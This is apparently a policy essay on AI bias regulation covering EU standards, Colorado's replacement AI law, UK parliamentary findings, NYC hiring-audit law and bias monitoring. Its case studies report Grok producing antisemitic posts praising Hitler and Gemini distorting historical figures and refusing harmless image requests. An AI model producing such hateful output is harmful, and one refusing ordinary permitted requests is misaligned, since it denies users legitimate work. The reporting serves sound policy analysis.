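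Work on prEN 18283 began in August 2024. In August 2026, the German standards institute, DIN, still listed it as a planned document in *Artificial Intelligence*. The draft still has several steps to go. The Commission checks each standard it has requested, and then national members and others comment in a public enquiry. Commission officials blamed the general delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that they would skip the usual formal vote on AI standards that did well in the enquiry and deal with the remaining comments in the next edition. They called this exceptional and temporary. The committee finalised another draft, prEN 18228 on risk management, in December 2025 and sent it for the Commission's check (ETUC, 2026).

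The published scope of prEN 18283 covers bias in the data and bias from the algorithm's design. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it also covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That phrase leaves out the applicant, who may well object to a bias that neither the provider nor the deployer minds. The omission may only reflect how engineers write requirements.

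This objection is partly about who writes the rules. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the standards bodies under the Act, questioned whether technical standardisation is a feasible and legitimate way to settle matters of fundamental rights, and noted that the bias standard was still being drafted. A complaint to the European Ombudsman objected that the Commission had not required the standards bodies to publish who sat on the committee or whose interests they represented. A standard can specify how to calculate an impact ratio and how many résumés to test, but whether a ratio of 0.9 is acceptable for a job or a mortgage is a political decision that neither legislators nor engineers have made so far.

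### Colorado's repeal of its duty of care

Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state AI law in May 2024. It covered high-risk systems in much the same areas as the European list, including jobs, housing, health care and lending. Its central provision required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome arising from a system's use. Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact every year (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

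The law never took effect. Businesses opposed it, Governor Jared Polis had reservations, and the legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, with support from the federal government. The state's attorney general then confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the replacement.

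The table compares the main duties in the 2024 Act with the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Duty | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
| Annual impact assessment | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report to the attorney general on discovering discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
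| Documentation for customers | Developers | Remains: uses, types of training data, known limits and risks, instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Notice that a system will influence the decision | Deployers | Remains; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Deployers | Remains: within 30 days, covering the decision and the system's part in it |
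| Chance to correct personal data and obtain human review | Deployers | Remains; review only as far as "commercially reasonable" |

Developers and deployers must also keep records for three years. Existing discrimination law still applies, and courts are to divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither party can now use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to check their contracts immediately in light of this change.

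PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Mintz, presents Colorado's new law as broader in some respects. The law applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, so it covers an employer that uses software to rank candidates even if a manager makes the final choice. California's rules focus on systems that replace or nearly replace human judgement.

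Colorado did retreat on bias, though, because SB 26-189 does not require anyone to test a system for discrimination. The remaining duties mostly help a person understand and contest a single decision, which rarely reveals group bias. Suppose Latoya Baker receives a clear explanation that the software scored her 7 out of 10 and the employer interviewed people who scored 8. She can correct an error in her employment dates, but she cannot discover that applicants with names like hers score lower on average, because that takes hundreds of comparisons and only the companies have the data.

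Enforcement also looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before going to court. The legislature expected the work to need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee and set aside $46,190 for it. The exemptions are wide. The law names health care as one of its areas, but most of its duties do not apply to health-care providers operating in Colorado under federal health privacy law, except in their own hiring. Federally supervised medical devices are also exempt. A patient may get only a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technologies.

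### What the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights found

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law leaves people poorly protected from AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. Witnesses described, among other harms, systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

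The committee found that UK laws that might apply to AI do so mainly at the point of deployment. Regulators have no power to test a system before its release, or to block it if the risk is unacceptable. The government's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, so developers can choose whether to show it their models. These findings are from UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary published with the report.

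Once a system is in use, people often do not know that it played a part in a decision about them. If they suspect it did, they may be unable to show what caused the harm. They may also struggle to find the right regulator, because responsibility is split among many bodies. The committee particularly criticized contracts through which large developers pass liability to their customers, who usually have fewer resources and know less about the risks. Colorado's ban on such clauses is one response.

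The committee recommended a dedicated AI Bill, with heavier duties for riskier systems and light ones for uses such as shopping or planning a party. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. This goes further than the EU, which relies on self-assessment for most uses. Every company in the supply chain would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to its role. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee suggested the EU's Act as a starting point for these duties. The committee also wanted a ban on some uses, including software that infers emotions, and a single independent regulator that could impose penalties.

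The committee accepted the basic idea of regulating by risk but rejected making only the final user responsible. A local council that buys a benefits tool cannot retrain the model inside it. If the law holds only the council responsible, the company best able to reduce the bias has no legal reason to do so.

The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but has not yet introduced a bill. Its deadline for answering the committee has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In practice, none of the three jurisdictions yet enforces AI-specific duties of this kind on hiring tools. New York City already enforces a narrower audit law on them.

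### When a general-purpose model slips into a high-stakes use

Rules about use depend on somebody recognising the use. Suppose the manager of a small firm pastes 40 résumés into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. Nobody sold the firm a hiring tool or registered one, and the applicants don't know that a chatbot screened them. The developer never intended this use, and the manager probably sees it as a way to save time.

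Under the EU's AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The company could therefore have to test and document a system it can't inspect. The rule at least gives regulators someone to hold responsible, but hardly any small firms would know about these duties, let alone be able to carry them out.

Colorado's law excludes chatbots that supply information or generate content if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their acceptable use policy forbids using their output in such decisions. It is arguable whether the manager's chatbot would still qualify. The developer never intended it to choose employees, but the manager did, and the law's phrase "intended by a person" doesn't specify which person. If the exclusion applies, the firm has none of the new duties, and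 the applicants must rely on ordinary discrimination law.

That second condition gives a developer's usage policy legal effect. OpenAI's October 2025 policy already barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified person to review the output in many consumer-facing uses of this kind, and required the business to disclose that it was using AI. Neither policy bans these uses outright, so a policy that only requires human review would apparently not meet Colorado's condition.

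Human review can also be superficial. The UK committee concluded that a person's mere presence in the process is not meaningful involvement. Colorado's definition, which is more demanding than most, requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to overrule the system, to look at the underlying evidence, and not to simply default to the output. The manager with 40 résumés has the authority but doesn't meet the evidence requirement, because he asked for five names to avoid reading the other 35.

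Supporters of use restrictions can fairly reply that the tools processing the most applications are products that vendors advertise and sell under contract, so a regulator can find them. Undeclared use is also a problem for delay, since the manager could do the same thing with any model that passed its tests but still had some bias. The provider of a hosted model can also, for example, detect requests to rank job applicants and refuse them or show a warning, though this means inspecting what customers type. Nobody can do this when the model's weights are open.

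I would not call the problem small, all the same.

If thousands of small firms consult the same chatbot, the same applicants may lose out at all of them, and no single firm would have enough data to reveal the pattern.

### Stereotypes in ordinary conversation

A rule about hiring or lending does not affect the stories, jokes and explanations that make up most of what people ask chatbots for. Under use restrictions alone, a developer would not have to correct the surplus of female administrators found in the story experiment.

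The same gap exists for advice. If the female data engineer in the earlier example applies for a lesser job because of the advice she got, she has been harmed, but no employer has made a decision about her. The European list and Colorado's definition both focus on decisions that an organisation makes about a person, so they would not normally cover a choice she makes herself on poor advice.

Defenders of use restrictions can answer that this is deliberate. They can argue that lawmakers should put the heaviest duties where harm is greatest and easiest to prove, and that a legal duty to write unbiased stories would involve the state in judging fiction. The EU does regulate some output whatever its purpose. Its 2026 amendments ban systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and a provider can break the ban by failing to take adequate precautions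 against a foreseeable result. But an inspector can recognise a single image of that kind, while a law on stereotyped stories would have to regulate proportions across many stories. Legislators would have to decide whether women should make up half the characters in a given job or match their actual share of it.

How well restricting consequential uses works depends on whether biased conversation changes what people think and do. If it has little effect, the restriction deals with most of the harm. But if recruiters absorb stereotypes from a chatbot and then reject applicants without using any software, the restriction doesn't address the cause. Developers can at least measure bias in a model's responses once it is in use, and correct it if the model is hosted.

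## The case for releasing the model, monitoring it and correcting it

Supporters of monitoring want developers to release a model and correct its biases as they appear, including biases in stories and advice that restrictions on use don't cover. The case is strongest for hosted models, which the provider can change after release.

### What only real use can show

Many biases depend on circumstances that a developer cannot foresee, such as the company details that mattered in the hiring experiments. For example, a letting agency's chatbot in Lisbon might answer enquiries less helpfully when they are written in Brazilian Portuguese. A tester in California would probably not think to compare Brazilian with European Portuguese, but after a month the agency would have thousands of replies in which someone could find the difference.

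Models also change after release. A provider may update a model or rewrite its instructions many times a year, so a test run before launch soon describes a version no longer in use. Supporters of delay therefore need monitoring too, unless they want every update to wait for a full review.

A developer that releases a hosted model can study the faults people encounter when they use it, which it could not do by waiting. Its users also benefit from the first day. Economists make a more general argument for learning by use.

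A provider can often correct a hosted model within days, but the model can harm people from its release until its repair, and most of that time may pass before anyone notices the fault. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 50 applicants a day and takes three days to repair. If somebody notices the bias after a week, the model wrongly rejects 500 people before it is fixed. If nobody notices for a year, it wrongly rejects more than 18,000, and the quick repair barely reduces that total.

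Those applicants never agreed to help test a product. Supporters of monitoring can answer that an employer with good records can reconsider the people a faulty version rejected while the job is still open. Once the job is filled, an applicant may have to sue under ordinary discrimination law.

### Ways to monitor a model for bias

One method is for the provider to sample conversations at random. Software removes names, addresses and other identifying details. A second model then picks out the conversations that mention a group and labels how the chatbot described that group. To protect privacy, analysts see only counts, or summaries that combine many users' conversations.

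The sample has to be large if the fault is rare. If a chatbot insults a group in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing every case. A sample of 30,000 has about a 5% chance. Unequal treatment of users is even harder to find by sampling, because the provider usually does not know a user's race or religion, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk.

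Repeated matched-pair tests avoid this problem because the tester invents the people. The provider runs the same paired inputs after every update and compares the results with those of the previous version. These tests also need large samples. In the earlier example, a tool recommended 50 of 100 résumés with one kind of name and 45 of 100 with another. If the two sets contain different résumés, chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The tester would need about 800 résumés in each set before a five-point gap became hard to explain by chance. A large provider can easily run such a test, but a firm that hires ten people a year would never gather that much evidence from its own applicants.

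Outside auditors, who do not profit from the result, can also monitor the model for bias. Cen and Alur (2024) emphasise in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit depends on the auditor's access to the system and the evidence collected. An auditor who can only send questions to a model can run matched-pair tests, but needs access to the logs to see what customers ask and measure how the model treated real people.

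Complaints and incident reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they work best for faults people can see. A user who receives an insulting reply can send a screenshot of it to a newspaper, but Latoya Baker cannot see Claire's score.

A provider can commit to a threshold before launch to ensure that it acts on the results. It might promise that if a test on 2,000 résumés gives an impact ratio below 0.8, it will restore the previous version within two days and tell its customers. Without such a rule, each bad result leads to a new argument about whether the bias is serious enough to justify the cost of a repair, and the people who would pay for it usually decide.

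### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose employees for promotion. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day.

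The audits report impact ratios. If a tool advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the women's impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention of US enforcement agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have to advance at least 48% of women to reach 0.8. When a tool only scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

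The rule is a rough guide. A tool that advances 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women also has a ratio of 0.75, but chance could easily explain a difference of three people. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing the figure, although publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted reports.

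Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, for instance because the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion, so it can apply to one employer and not to another that uses the same software. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

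Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to publish selectively, since a poor result could help somebody sue them. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

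Results were less favourable in a larger collection of audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits*, and 53% of these contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be reconciled with the earlier result because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2% of ratios are low and fall at random, about half of such reports will include at least one. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

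The audits could have missed more disparities because, in 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 54 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 25 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 25 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's true selection rate is 54/125, or 43.2%, and the ratio falls to 0.72. If all 25 are women whom the tool advanced, the ratio rises to about 1.05. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, 28% were below 0.8.

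Some audits could not have detected bias. The law permits test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and some auditors used randomly generated scores, which contain no information about the tool. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

The city did little to find these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing the law's first two years. When auditors called the city's information line with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations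 in the same audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Enforcement will therefore still depend on complaints from applicants, who rarely know that a tool has treated them unfairly.

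Local Law 144 is a poor test of monitoring because it includes no duty to correct. It also binds the employer rather than the vendor, although it is usually the vendor that can change the model. The law did affect at least one employer, which told Wright and colleagues that it had decided not to use such tools for jobs in the city. So many audits are missing that researchers cannot tell whether any tool has become fairer.

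### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it suggested that Adolf Hitler would be the best person to deal with anti-white hatred, and blamed people with Jewish surnames for extreme anti-white activism. Users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, complained. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that xAI was removing posts by the next day.

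xAI traced the behaviour to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that brought old instructions back into use. Grok's instructions were not to avoid politically incorrect statements, and they led it to copy the tone of the posts it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended Grok's replies on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and published Grok's new system prompt.

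The correction was fast but incomplete. The new prompt still told Grok to assume that the media were biased and to trust its own "knowledge and values", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Within a week, xAI changed Grok's instructions again because the newest model, Grok 4, had been looking up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. In November the European Commission was again in touch with X about hate speech from Grok, and a spokesman called the output "appalling" (Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025)).

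In practice, Turkey blocked only some posts, though some news reports said it had blocked Grok itself. On 9 July an Ankara court ordered 50 posts blocked, and X then removed some and hid the rest from users in Turkey. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* explains that the confusion arose because prosecutors also obtained an order against Grok, which the authorities did not carry out. A minister confirmed at the time that there was no total ban, but threatened one if necessary. In September a court ordered a block on Grok's X account, which X had not enforced when Nazli (2025) reported the order in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*.

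The prosecutors' objections in the Turkish case concerned insults to President Erdogan, to the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and to religious values, and had little to do with prejudice against groups. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison, and critics of the government say it often uses these laws against dissent (Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025)). Because a provider can correct a hosted model, a government can also press the provider to remove criticism of the government.

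Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate Grok after it insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. His letter cited risks to fundamental rights as well as offensive output, according to *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe* (Tar, 2025). He also warned that Poland could ban X.

The Commission contacted X that week and summoned xAI's representatives to a technical meeting the following Monday. On 19 September it sent X written questions, some of them about the antisemitic posts (PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*). It opened a formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026, after people had used the chatbot to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)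 presents those images as the main concern and does not mention the antisemitic posts. Gawkowski nevertheless said the Commission had acted at Poland's request. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, almost 17 months after the posts.

A company can switch off its own chatbot faster than a regulator can collect evidence and hear a defence. But xAI acted quickly because the fault was public and anyone could recognise it. A chatbot that gave Jewish users slightly worse career advice in private conversations would have produced no posts to share, and might have gone on doing so for years.

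The episode also supports some testing before release, at least of updates. A few hundred standard questions about different groups would take minutes to run and might well have exposed the problem. xAI could also have given the update to a small share of users first. It may have lacked the staff to do either. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

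### What the Digital Services Act will require of ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because its search function alone has about 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

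OpenAI will have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service and take steps to reduce them. These include negative effects on fundamental rights, and Article 34 of the Act expressly lists non-discrimination as one of those rights. OpenAI must therefore examine whether ChatGPT's design or operation disadvantages particular groups. For example, if ChatGPT nearly always recommends men when people ask for a good lawyer in Lyon, it would be reasonable to investigate. However, the Act does not prohibit every biased answer or specify a maximum gap between groups.

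The Act also lets outsiders scrutinise OpenAI. The company must pay for independent audits and publish reports. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's remedies are adequate. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, have a right to the service's publicly accessible data. These provisions could solve some of the access problems that hampered research in New York.

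It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation is based on its search function, but many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission takes a narrower view, the duties would cover an answer about migrants and crime that draws on web pages, but perhaps not a story about a female administrator written without a search.

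X has shown how a company can use such uncertainty. None of the three annual risk reports it has published under the Act assessed Grok, although Grok answers users on the platform. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission's investigation may settle the question for other chatbots as well.

Enforcement can take years. The European Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also penalised obstacles to outside monitoring, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for blocking researchers' access to public data.

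### When monitoring has led to correction

The clearest record of correction comes from an older technology, software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. All three companies' products made most of their errors on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on newer versions and added two more companies.

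| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, had much higher error rates, which suggests that public criticism helped. But nobody had measured those two companies earlier, and the other three may already have been working on improvements. Five companies are also too few to establish a general rule.

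Still, the audit had advantages that New York's system lacks. The researchers chose whom to test and published the results under the companies' names, whereas New York employers can decide that the law does not cover them. The named companies also ran the software themselves and could replace it. Because the researchers retested with the same photographs, they could show which companies had improved and by how much.

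The photographs also had agreed answers, so the errors were hard to dispute. Grok's praise of Hitler was just as clearly a fault. Biases without an agreed answer, such as the surplus of female administrators in stories, are easier to dispute, so the developer and its critics would have to agree on a test and a threshold beforehand.

Corrections also have to reach the versions people use. A provider that hosts its model can move all its customers to a corrected version, but an employer who downloaded open weights may never hear about the fault.

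## The case against restricting models on grounds of bias

Restricting, monitoring or delaying a model on grounds of bias requires somebody to define bias and decide how much is too much. Opponents of restriction do not want governments to do this. They can dislike prejudice, and hope that companies voluntarily reduce bias in their models, without accepting that such bias justifies legal limits on a model's release or use. Their arguments rest on disagreement about bias, on free speech, on existing law and on truthfulness, and a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

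### Disagreement about what counts as bias

If people cannot agree on what bias is, a law against it imposes one side's view on everyone else. Some of the disagreement is political, but reasonable definitions can also conflict mathematically. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a bank loan, and 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay it. In both groups, the bank's model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not. Its error rates are therefore the same for both groups, but it approves 74 applicants from the first and 50 from the second.

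Suppose a bank's lending model approves 74% of applicants in one group and 50% in a second. A critic could call the model biased against the second group because the impact ratio is 50/74, or 0.68. The bank could answer that the model makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. Another critic could say it is too lenient towards the second group, because 10% of that group's approved borrowers default, compared with under 3% in the first. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to reject more people who would repay or lend to more people who would not. A legislature that required equal approval rates would be choosing one idea of fairness over the others, and opponents of restriction would rather leave that choice to banks and their customers.

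Opponents of Colorado's 2024 law thought its definition of discrimination was one-sided, because it made an exception for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Colorado was banning the discrimination it disliked and promoting the kind it favoured. But the exception was narrower than that. It applied to systems whose sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for those reasons, according to the text that the lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues quote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). An employer could have used such a system to advertise a job to more women, but the wording does not mention preferring them once they had applied.

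Competing definitions of bias agree on many cases. If a tool scores Claire Baker above Latoya Baker on otherwise identical résumés, hardly anyone would defend the result, and few people would dispute a law limited to such cases. Without a law, the developer's staff and the annotators they hire decide what counts as bias, and voters cannot remove them.

### Model output as speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to control what private people say. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which campaign for free expression, apply this principle to AI, arguing that developers exercise editorial judgement when they choose training text and decide how a model should behave. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display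 as protected expression. The Court wrote that it was "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance".

The groups add that users have their own right to receive information, even information the government considers false. On this reasoning, a state could not order a developer to balance the sexes of the administrators in its model's stories, just as it could not order a novelist to do so.

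The argument is much stronger for stories than for decisions. The Supreme Court observed in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only," even though the sign is made of words. The score a tool gives Latoya Baker is part of a hiring decision in much the same way.

It is also debatable whether a stereotype in a chatbot's story is the developer's speech. *Moody* concerned companies that selected posts written by people. Nobody at a chatbot company selects the chatbot's sentences, and a developer that tries to remove stereotypes can hardly call them its message. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Still, a law that required developers to portray women in fiction a certain way would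 dictate content even if the stereotype was unintentional, so the objection to it remains serious.

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so it gives a developer no reason to release a biased model. A company that holds one back is using its own First Amendment freedom to decide what it publishes.

### Discrimination law and the person who decides

Discrimination law already applies to employers, lenders and landlords whatever tools they use. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race breaks the law whether the employer relied on a hunch, a consultant or a model. Connecticut made this explicit in a law that took effect on 1 October 2026, under which using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

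Opponents argue that models need no bias rules of their own because existing law already applies to whoever makes the decision. They also object to duties that apply before anyone has proved discrimination. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the US Justice Department's objection that Colorado's 2024 law required companies to monitor and correct their systems "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness".

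A discrimination claim requires someone to suspect discrimination and then prove it, and the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found both difficult for people affected by AI systems. A lawyer can question a manager about his reasons, but the provider may have replaced the model that produced the score by the time a case reaches court. Existing law would be easier to use if employers had to disclose the model's role in a decision and keep records, so people who prefer discrimination law to new restrictions have good reason to support those two duties, which Colorado kept.

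The argument also depends on existing law staying as it is. US employment law has long prohibited some practices that have a "disparate impact", meaning that they disadvantage a group without a good business reason, even if the employer intended no harm. This is the part of the law best suited to a tool that marks down applicants for gaps in employment and so rejects more women. But in its case against Colorado, the Justice Department argues that liability for disparate impact forces companies to discriminate. Without that liability, a rejected woman would usually have to prove that somebody meant to treat her worse, which is very hard when software produced her score.

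### Overcorrection and Gemini's pictures of people

Attempts to remove bias can make a model less truthful. If a user asks who signed the Declaration of Independence, the correct answer is a list of white men, and a model that varied the list for balance would be wrong. Opponents of restrictions fear that developers under legal pressure to avoid unequal output will favor false answers over accurate ones that carry legal risk.

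Their main example is from February 2024. Google had just used a model called Imagen 2 to add image generation to its chatbot, which it renamed Gemini that month. Users found that it changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings as well as the Founding Fathers and German soldiers described earlier. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people while accepting the same requests for other groups.

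Google paused the model's generation of images of people on 22 February, and Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, publicly explained why the next day. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not produce only one ethnic group. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

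Raghavan did not describe the mechanism in detail. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suggested that software might be adding words about ethnicity to users' requests before they reached the image model. That would explain the pictures well. A hidden instruction to vary ethnicity does no harm when the request is for "a doctor", because doctors can be of any race, but it produces a historically false picture when the request is for "a German soldier in 1943".

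Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the ability to generate pictures of people to return within weeks, but it took six months. In late August 2024 Google began to restore it with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers writing in English. The model still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. A poor remedy for bias therefore left every user unable to generate pictures of people for half a year, although no regulator had ordered the remedy or the pause.

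Gemini is good evidence that a crude correction can do more damage than the bias it targets, but weaker evidence that correction in general makes models less truthful. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the broader claim, citing more than a decade of research on AI systems. When a bias is itself an error, removing it improves accuracy. Microsoft's face-analysis software, for example, became more accurate when the company corrected most of its errors on darker-skinned women. The bank in the earlier example does face a trade-off, because equal approval rates would mean more mistaken loan decisions. A sensible rule would distinguish between these cases and would not penalise a developer for reporting an accurate but unequal statistic.

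People who make the truthfulness argument also tend to assume that a model would be accurate if developers left it alone. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reply that no unaltered model exists. A model fresh from pre-training reproduces patterns in text, whether or not they are true, and is poor at many useful tasks, so developers have to shape it. Each choice they make reflects somebody's judgement. xAI describes Grok as designed to answer "to only evidence and reason", but in July 2025 the company had to rewrite Grok's instructions after it praised Hitler.

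### What the US government has ordered and proposed

The US government has adopted much of the case against bias rules, especially the argument about truthfulness. Three documents set out its position.

| Document | Whom it binds | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order of July 2025 on "woke AI" | Federal agencies that buy language models; vendors only through their contracts | Agencies may buy only models that meet tests of truthfulness and neutrality |
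| Order of December 2025 on state AI laws | Federal officials; no state or company directly | Officials must challenge some state laws and withhold some funding |
| Proposal of July 2026 on accuracy | Nobody while it is a proposal; guidance if adopted | Companies that secretly steer a model's output could face a federal case for deception |

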